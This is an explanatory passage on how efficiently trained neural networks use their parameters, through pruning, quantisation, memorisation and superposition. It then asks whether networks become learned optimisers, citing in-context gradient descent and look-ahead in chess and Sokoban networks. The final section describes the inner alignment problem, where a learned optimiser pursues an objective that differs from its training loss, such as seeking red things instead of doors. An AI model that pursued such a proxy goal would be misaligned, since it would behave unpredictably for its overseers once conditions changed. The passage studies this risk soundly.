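A close fit to one machine can also be a disadvantage. Thompson planned to test each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. Developers of large models also have reason to avoid a close fit, because the same weights have to work on thousands of chips.

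## Do trained networks use their parameters efficiently?

A network uses its parameters efficiently if it reaches a low loss for the number of parameters it has or operations it performs. The ordinary loss contains no term for size, so any pressure towards efficiency has to come from the network's limited capacity. For example, in the earlier linear network with three inputs and one hidden unit, training rotates that unit towards the direction that lowers the error most.

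The same network can reproduce its input exactly with three hidden units, so a fourth is redundant. Once the error is zero, every slope of the loss is zero, and training leaves the spare unit as it is. Training therefore doesn't push a network that has fitted its data to free capacity, unless a penalty such as weight decay still applies. Even before that point, gradient descent follows only changes that lower the loss immediately, and merging two redundant units doesn't lower the loss until the freed unit has learned something else.

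One would therefore expect more waste in image classifiers, which often fit all their training examples, than in large language models, which don't.

### Lottery tickets

Researchers usually look for wasted parameters by pruning, which sets some of a trained network's weights to zero. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained small image classifiers, removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their original starting values and trained again. After several rounds, they had subnetworks that contained less than a fifth of the weights but matched the full network's accuracy when trained alone. They called these subnetworks winning tickets. Some learned faster than the full network and did better on new images. The same subnetworks did worse when trained from new random starting weights.

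A larger version of the two-weight ReLU network shows how the starting weights can matter. Suppose it has ten hidden units, every output weight starts at 1, and each input weight starts at a small random value that is equally likely to be positive or negative. A unit can learn only if its input weight starts positive, so all ten fail in one run out of 1,024. The trained network needs only one working unit, so we can prune the other nine. The remaining unit will learn the task again if we reset it to its original weights, but it will fail half the time if we draw new ones.

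*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* also recounts a bolder conjecture that was proposed but not tested in the original paper. The conjecture is that large networks are easier to train because SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subset of their weights.

The method has not become a practical way to train networks, because finding a ticket requires training the full network several times. On larger image classifiers, researchers also had to reset the weights to values from early in training instead of the initial ones. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open issues.

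### Pruning language models

Studies of language models usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain about the next token as it would be if five tokens were equally likely.

Until recently, most researchers pruned language models in a single step with little or no retraining, and performance collapsed once they removed much more than about 70% of the weights. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, removed weights gradually while training continued on another 524 million tokens. They estimated how much the loss would rise if they set a weight w to zero as

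½ × curvature × w²

By this measure, a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 scores 0.5, and a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1 scores 0.05, so pruning removes the larger weight first. The table shows the perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles after pruning. The first row gives the results of SparseGPT, a standard one-step method, without retraining.

| Model and method | Intact | 70% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
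|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, one step | 5.47 | 26.02 | 1,514 | 5,619 | no valid result |
| Llama 2 7B, gradual | 5.47 | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |
| Llama 2 13B, gradual | 4.88 | 6.64 | 10.04 | 12.72 | 22.07 |
| Qwen3 8B, gradual | 6.93 | 9.00 | 13.49 | 16.08 | 23.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, gradual | 5.12 | 6.71 | 10.08 | 12.98 | 21.85 |

The difference between the first two rows comes entirely from the method. The method also matters at a lower level of pruning. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters, after losing half its weights, had a perplexity of 1,818 when the researchers simply removed the smallest weights and 14.84 with the best method they tried. A failed attempt at pruning is therefore weak evidence that a network needs all its weights.

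However, perplexity can make a pruned model look better than it is. Jang and colleagues also gave Qwen3 8B a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 87.6% of them intact, 28.1% with 70% of its weights removed, and 2.4% with 90% removed. In one problem, someone earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and $12 an hour for five hours of overtime. The model with 70% removed wrote fluently and worked out the overtime rate correctly, but added only one hour of it and answered $412 instead of $460. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lottery LLM Hypothesis, Rethinking What Abilities Should LLM Compression Preserve?*, complain that compression research mostly judges models by perplexity and simple questions.

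The fraction of weights removed also overstates the saving in memory, because a computer has to record where the remaining weights are. Removing 95% of the weights from Llama 2 7B reduced the memory it needed from 13.6 to 2.19 gigabytes, a factor of about 6 instead of 20.

### Fewer bits per weight

Quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few values, can test whether a network stores its weights more precisely than it needs to. Jang and colleagues rounded the remaining weights of their pruned Qwen3 8B models. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 made almost no difference. With 4 bits, perplexity rose by 0.41 for the model with 70% of its weights removed, and by 0.18 for the one with 90% removed.

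With 70% of the weights removed, storing each remaining weight in 4 bits takes 1.2 bits per original weight. Recording which weights remain takes at least another 0.88 bits, bringing the total to about 2.1 bits per original weight instead of 16. Perplexity rises from 6.93 to 9.41. Most of the bits in a stored model are therefore unnecessary for predicting ordinary text fairly well.

Networks seem to have less unused capacity as training goes on. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that rounding a finished model's parameters does more damage the more text the model has trained on, as one would expect if training gradually fills that capacity.

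### Why not train the small network directly?

If a network works with half its weights, training a network of that size from the start might save effort. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested this with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture. They trained a network on 200 billion tokens, removed half its prunable weights, and trained the remainder on 50 billion more. They then trained networks of the same reduced architecture from random weights, either on the last 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table shows some of the resulting perplexities.

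| What they removed (method) | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 9.41 | 10.77 | 9.01 |
| Channels (Minitron) | 9.01 | 11.17 | 8.69 |
| Channels and attention heads (FLAP) | 7.97 | 11.34 | 8.82 |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 8.37 | 10.66 | 8.57 |

Pruned networks had a clear advantage over networks trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. This advantage shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more of the network, and nearly vanished when they removed 81% of it. With 250 billion tokens, training from scratch gave better results than removing half the layers, but slightly worse results than removing individual weights.

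Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps its advantage only when it removes individual weights, which suggests that the surviving weights hold knowledge that more training can't easily replace. But FLAP doesn't fit this conclusion, because it removes whole channels and heads and still has the largest lead in the last comparison. Also, although both methods used 250 billion tokens, pruning took about 1.6 times as much computation as training a small network throughout, because the larger network processed the first 200 billion.

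Pruning makes more economic sense if the large network already exists. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pruned eight-billion-parameter model that beat two others with much less training of its own, but the comparison leaves out the training of the larger model it was pruned from.

The *'NN sparsity' directory*, an online collection of research, states that pruned-size networks "typically cannot be trained from scratch" and mentions a common explanation that large networks have smoother loss landscapes. Xu and colleagues found a much smaller effect. For individual weights, the difference between 8.57 and 8.37 corresponds to a loss only 0.02 higher.

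Still, the smaller architecture can represent a slightly better solution than training from scratch found, because the pruned network is one possible setting of its weights. Training from scratch may have got stuck in a bad minimum, as in the experiment where students with 17 neurons usually failed to match a 17-neuron teacher and students with 19 usually succeeded. Or the small network may just have been learning more slowly, since a language model's loss is generally still falling when training stops. In either case, extra parameters can help training find a solution that doesn't need all of them afterwards.

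### How much a parameter can store

The number of bits a network stores per parameter is a more direct measure of how fully it uses its capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings. No rule can predict such strings, so a model can lower its loss only by memorising them.

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token holds 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so the strings hold 704,000 bits. If training reduces the model's average uncertainty from 11 bits per token to 1, the model has stored 640,000 bits. When Morris and colleagues trained models of many sizes on more and more strings, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised this only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

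In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and counted only the facts that the models could later recall. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity.

The similar figures across model sizes suggest that training fills most of the capacity it can reach. That capacity is only about a quarter of the 16 bits each weight occupies, which may be why rounding weights to 8 bits does so little harm. But these experiments measure how networks store unrelated facts, and a network could store facts compactly while using far more parameters than it needs for arithmetic.

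They also show why language models stay under pressure to use their parameters efficiently. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B can store about 29 billion bits, but it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If only two bits of each token were unpredictable, memorising all the tokens would take 30 trillion bits, about a thousand times the model's capacity.

### More features than dimensions

Networks can also save space by representing more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent three features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). It can give each feature a direction, 120° apart:

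(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, the layer holds (1, 0). The next layer reads out the features by taking the dot product with each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLUs turn the negative values into zero, leaving the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0.

If the first two features are both present, the layer holds their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings after the ReLUs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is 0. So the scheme is accurate only if features rarely occur together.

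Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The average squared error, added up over the three features, is

1.5p² + 1.5p³

Alternatively, the layer could represent two features perfectly and always output p for the third, with an error of p(1 − p). Superposition has the lower error when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, its error is about 0.004, compared with 0.048 for representing only two features. At p = 0.5, its error is 0.56, compared with 0.25.

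Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that small networks trained on sparse features learned arrangements of this kind, including a regular pentagon that fits five features into two dimensions. Scarcity has the effect the argument requires in such a network, because interference between features raises the loss and training can reduce that interference by moving the features' directions apart.

Superposition saves more dimensions than weights, since the network still needs weights to write and read each feature. It also makes waste harder to find, because one neuron may help represent many features. Removing that neuron can slightly damage all of them, even if none depends on it completely.

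### Free directions

Some changes to a network's weights, such as moving along the curve ab = 1 in the two-weight network, do not affect the network's output. This is called degeneracy, and singular learning theory measures it.

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources of degeneracy in a network. First, activations in a layer can be linearly dependent, for instance if one neuron always equals the sum of two others. If the next layer has 1,000 neurons, that one dependence creates 1,000 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the network's output. Second, the gradients backpropagated to a layer can be linearly dependent. Third, several ReLUs can be active on the same training examples.

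In a small example, two neurons compute max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), with output weights 3 and 5. The training inputs are (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, −3), so both neurons are active on the first two inputs and neither is active on the third. The network's outputs are 13, 11 and 0.

If we change the first neuron to max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the second output weight to 2, the output for the input (1, 2) is still 13 (3 × 3 + 2 × 2), and the other two outputs also stay the same. More generally, we can add any positive multiple c of the second neuron's input weights to the first neuron's and subtract 3c from the second output weight. All these networks have the same loss on the training examples. But for the new input (2, −1), the original network outputs 6 and the changed one outputs 3.

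A group of s neurons that are always active together generally provides s² free directions. Four such neurons have 16, while four neurons that are active on different sets of examples have four, one for rescaling each neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues show how to rewrite a ReLU network so that each free direction from shared activity patterns or dependent activations corresponds to a missing connection. A network can thus have spare parameters even if no individual weight looks removable.

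Even the smallest ReLU network that can perform a task has some degeneracy, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged. Some degeneracy is therefore not waste that could be removed.

Weight decay removes some of the freedom and limits how many neurons a network needs. Jacot, Golikov and colleagues prove in *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs* that with N training examples and ReLU-like activations, a network can achieve any local minimum of the penalised loss with at most N(N + 1) neurons in each hidden layer. The penalised loss depends on a layer only through the dot products between examples before and after the activation function. These form two symmetric N × N matrices, which together have N(N + 1) independent entries. Each neuron adds a contribution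 to both matrices, and by a theorem in geometry, a layer needs no more neurons than there are independent entries.

The limit is 12 neurons for three examples but 3.6 billion for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, far more than anyone uses. Jacot and colleagues constructed a case that needs N²/4 neurons, but found that ordinary tasks need far fewer than N².

Weight decay doesn't necessarily remove the surplus, though. A neuron with input and output weights of 1 has a sum of squared weights of 2. Two copies with weights of about 0.71 together compute the same function, and their sum of squares is also 2, so merging them wouldn't reduce the penalty.

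### Can language models shrink dramatically?

Researchers disagree about whether well-trained language models can be compressed massively. Some argue that a larger network mainly gives training more places to search, so the solution it finds can be small even in a huge network. They cite lottery tickets as evidence, and expect the fraction of removable weights to rise with network size. They also argue that removing individual weights is a poor test of compressibility, because a simple solution could be spread over all of them.

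Sceptics reply that a language model always has more to learn. If training finds a good algorithm that uses a tenth of the model's parameters, it will use the rest to learn another algorithm or memorise facts. They suspect that reports of extreme compression come from undertrained models or from low standards for whether a compressed model still works.

The mathematics scores support the complaint about standards. There is also some evidence that undertrained models are easier to prune. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that removing two of every four weights, before any repair, raised the perplexity of Llama 2 13B from 4.57 to 8.39 and that of Llama 3 8B from 5.83 to 21.58. These are increases in loss of 0.61 and 1.31. Llama 3 8B had trained on over seven times as much text, but it is also smaller, and one-step pruning may exaggerate the difference. With gradual pruning, Qwen3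 8B lost slightly less than Llama 2 7B, although it had trained on far more text.

Jang and colleagues' results are mixed on whether larger models are more compressible. Removing 90% of the weights did slightly less damage to larger models, raising the loss by 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, 0.72 for Llama 2 13B and 0.68 for Qwen2.5 32B. But removing 99% raised the loss more for the two larger models, by 1.51 and 1.45, than for the smallest, by 1.28. All three models had the same amount of retraining, however, and larger models may need more.

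The best test of whether the removed weights were idle may be to compare a pruned model with one built at the smaller size. Jang and colleagues removed 90.5% of the weights from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which left about as many as in a 125-million-parameter model from the same family. The pruned model had a perplexity of 25.2, only a little better than the small model's 27.6. If most of the large model's weights had been idle, the pruned model's perplexity should have stayed close to the 14.84 that the large model could still achieve with half its weights.

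## Do trained networks become optimisers themselves?

Storing a procedure for finding answers can take much less of a network's capacity than storing the answers. A network might therefore reach a lower loss by learning to search for a good answer each time it runs. The optimiser used in training would then have produced a network that is itself a learned optimiser.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can produce networks that are themselves optimisers, which they call mesa-optimisers. By their definition, an optimiser searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, an image classifier can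 have a very low loss without searching for anything.

### When search pays

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits whenever the network runs, and it has to spread the rest over all the situations. Each situation then gets

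(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 bits to divide equally among the situations a network faces, and that building a search procedure uses 600 of them but adds 10 bits in every situation. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without search and only 50 with it, because just 400 bits are left to divide. With 200 situations, each gets 5 bits without search and 12 with it. Search gives each situation more bits once there are more than 60 situations.

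In the model, nothing learned for one situation helps with another. In practice, a good rule of thumb often works in many situations, so stored rules are more competitive than they are in the model.

A second argument is about compression. A list of the turns through a maze gets longer as the maze grows, but a general method for finding a path stays the same length. If training favours short descriptions, a network trained on only one maze might still learn the general method.

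Hubinger and colleagues expect learned optimisers to be more likely when:

- the task has many different instances with a common structure, as chess does;
- the network is large, and training favours simple solutions;
- the network has a memory, which gives it time for longer calculations;
- the task involves predicting people, who often optimise.

In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger and colleagues expect trained networks to be less likely to become optimisers when simple rules solve the task, when training penalises slow calculations, or when programmers have already built a search into the system. Gradient descent must also be able to reach a search procedure through changes that each lower the loss. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because an incomplete search procedure may be useless, like most pieces of a program that computes parity.

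These arguments were theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Researchers have since looked for them in small transformers and game-playing networks.

### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

In in-context learning, a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, a prompt might pair the input 1 with the output 2 and the input 2 with the output 4, then give the input 3 and leave the model to supply the output.

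One way to answer is to fit the model y = wx by gradient descent. If w starts at 0 and the loss is half the average squared error, the slope is

−½(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −5

With a learning rate of 0.2, one step raises w to 1, so the prediction for the input 3 is 3.

An attention layer can make the same prediction without computing w. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these products to weight the examples' outputs:

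3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30

Multiplying this by 0.1 (the learning rate divided by the number of examples) gives 3. Both methods multiply the same numbers, only in a different order.

The layer can also subtract the new predictions of 1 and 2 from the two examples' outputs, leaving errors of 1 and 2. A second layer that repeats the calculation with these errors adds 1.5 to the answer, as a second step of gradient descent would, bringing it to 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to the correct answer, 6.

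von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, give weights that do this for any number of inputs and outputs. Their construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax of a standard transformer.

### What transformers trained on regression do

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained standard transformers on prompts of this kind, each with examples from a different linear function. The transformers learned to predict unseen functions about as well as least squares, the standard method for finding the best linear fit. They could also learn decision trees and small neural networks from examples in the prompt.

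Different methods can make the same predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues compared weights as well as predictions. They trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear functions with ten inputs, with ten examples in each prompt. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the weights constructed to perform that step, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged.

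When von Oswald and colleagues used larger inputs than in training, the trained layer's loss rose just as that of gradient descent did. In the example above, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 finds w = 2 in one step, but if the inputs and outputs are three times as large, the same learning rate gives w = 18.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. They matched a variant of gradient descent that also shrinks the inputs in the directions where they vary most, which evens out the curvature and speeds up the descent. With five separate layers, the predictions still matched this variant almost perfectly, but averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones no longer worked.

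It is debatable whether the single layer is an optimiser. It computes one weighted sum without comparing candidate solutions, and von Oswald and colleagues note that the same sum is a form of kernel smoothing, which predicts an output from the outputs of similar examples. The result may also depend heavily on the architecture. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of linear self-attention can do no better than a gradient step, so training such a layer well would produce one. The case for calling the network an optimiser is stronger with several layers, because each layer works on the errors left by the one before.

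Larger transformers may use another method. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2022) studied the same kind of task. According to *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023), the earlier study found behaviour like gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved like least squares. In the example, least squares gives w = 10/5 = 2 and the correct answer immediately.

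More recent theory extends these results to other tasks. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) covers classification, and *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) covers learning from rewards, though its guarantee holds only if training starts near the solution. The first paper also cites a 2024 finding that adversarial changes to a prompt that cause errors in one transformer often fail to cause them in another trained from a different random start, or in a classical learning algorithm. This suggests that they do not all run the same algorithm.

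### Do language models do the same?

These transformers were all trained on prompts that each contained examples of a single rule, so training directly rewarded learning from examples. Shen and colleagues argue that the regression results are weak evidence about language models, because those are trained on ordinary text. They tested the comparison on LLaMA 7B.

Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever their order, whereas a language model's answer depends on the order of the examples in its prompt. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam also depend on order, but Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA's answers depended on it significantly more.

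They also compared prompting the model with examples and fine-tuning it on the same examples by gradient descent. The ten most likely next tokens differed more between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples was much less effective than prompting. It reached 42% accuracy at sorting news articles by topic, and fine-tuning required 512 examples to reach 69%.

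The construction also needs more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's weights are far less sparse. This objection is weaker, because rotating a transformer's residual stream can make sparse weights dense without changing what the network computes.

The fine-tuning experiments are evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as gradient descent on the language model's own weights. They are less conclusive about gradient descent on a small model represented in the activations, as in the regression example. Shen and colleagues couldn't test every possible part of the network, so they fine-tuned only a few plausible ones, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

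*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes rival explanations of in-context learning, in which the model infers which task the examples come from, matches patterns with earlier text, or uses a few attention heads to carry a compact representation of the task. Not all of these involve a search, so in-context learning alone doesn't show that a language model is an optimiser.

### Building the optimiser in

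Designers build an optimiser into some architectures instead of relying on training to produce one. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaces attention with a layer that fits a linear model to the text so far. At every token, a standard solver finds the model that minimises squared error plus a small penalty on large weights. Training determines which regression problem each layer solves.

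The networks each had a billion parameters, were trained on 50 billion tokens and differed only in this type of layer. On Wikipedia articles, MesaNet had a perplexity of 11.49. Gated DeltaNet, the closest comparison, takes a single gradient step at each token instead of solving the whole problem, and had a perplexity of 11.58. Better optimisation inside the network therefore lowered the loss, but only by about 0.008.

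MesaNet needs more computation in return. Its solver normally takes 30 steps, though stopping it once the answer was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine without worsening predictions. An ordinary transformer had about the same average perplexity across several collections of text and was much better at retrieving information from its prompt, scoring 52% compared with MesaNet's 42%. So a built-in optimiser may not be the best use of a network's computation, even where it helps.

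### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess has the varied, branching positions in which Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be useful. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. They switched off the search and examined only the network, a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token.

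The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the changed board. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, the activations on that square must have contained information it needed.

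The important square was often one the player would reach only on a later move. Replacing the tenth-layer activations on the destination square of the player's second move (the third move, counting both sides) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

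Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often passes information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. When they set that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, the log-odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing all of the head's other 4,095 connections had much less effect.

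This is good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one, at least in these puzzles. But the puzzles were selected to make look-ahead likely. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply ended on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

Evidence that a network uses one future move does not show that it compares several plans. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, comes closer to showing a search, with evidence that the network considers alternative lines of play and processes information up to seven moves ahead. How much it does so depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned priors can override the network's look-ahead, so the network does not always act on the result.

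### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planning procedure. They trained simple classifiers to read planned moves from the network's activations, then followed how the plans formed. When they altered the plans in the activations, the network's behaviour changed, so the plans help determine what it does.

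The plans appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to play better when given more time to compute before acting, which is another sign of planning. Bush and colleagues say the algorithm strongly resembles a search that works forwards and backwards in parallel. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), by Taufeeque and colleagues, explains in more detail how a Sokoban network plans, describing the channels that represent paths and the operations that extend them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* counts both studies among those that showed that the circuits they identified affect the network's output.

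The Sokoban network is probably the best example of a learned optimiser so far, and it meets several of Hubinger and colleagues' conditions, including having a memory and training on puzzles that call for planning. The chess network fits less well, because it learned to look ahead even though the full engine already has a search. Both examples come from games in which planning helps, so they reveal little about how common learned optimisers are elsewhere. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the evidence from both games as task-specific and limited to a fixed horizon. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites work in which networks solve arithmetic problems with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm.

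### What a learned optimiser would aim at

Even when low loss does favour a learned optimiser, its objective can differ from the loss used in training. In the regression example, training lowers the error on the final question, while the procedure inside the network lowers the error on the examples in the prompt. These go together as long as every example follows the same rule as the question. If someone mistakenly writes −4 instead of 4 as the second output, the attention layer predicts

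0.1 × (3 × 2 − 6 × 4) = −1.8

It has taken a correct step of gradient descent on the examples, but its answer is further from 6 than before.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the problem of making the two objectives agree. It arises because training selects networks by their outputs, not by the objective they use to produce them. In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. An agent that searches for doors and one that searches for red things would behave identically in these mazes and have the same loss. Their behaviour would differ only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.
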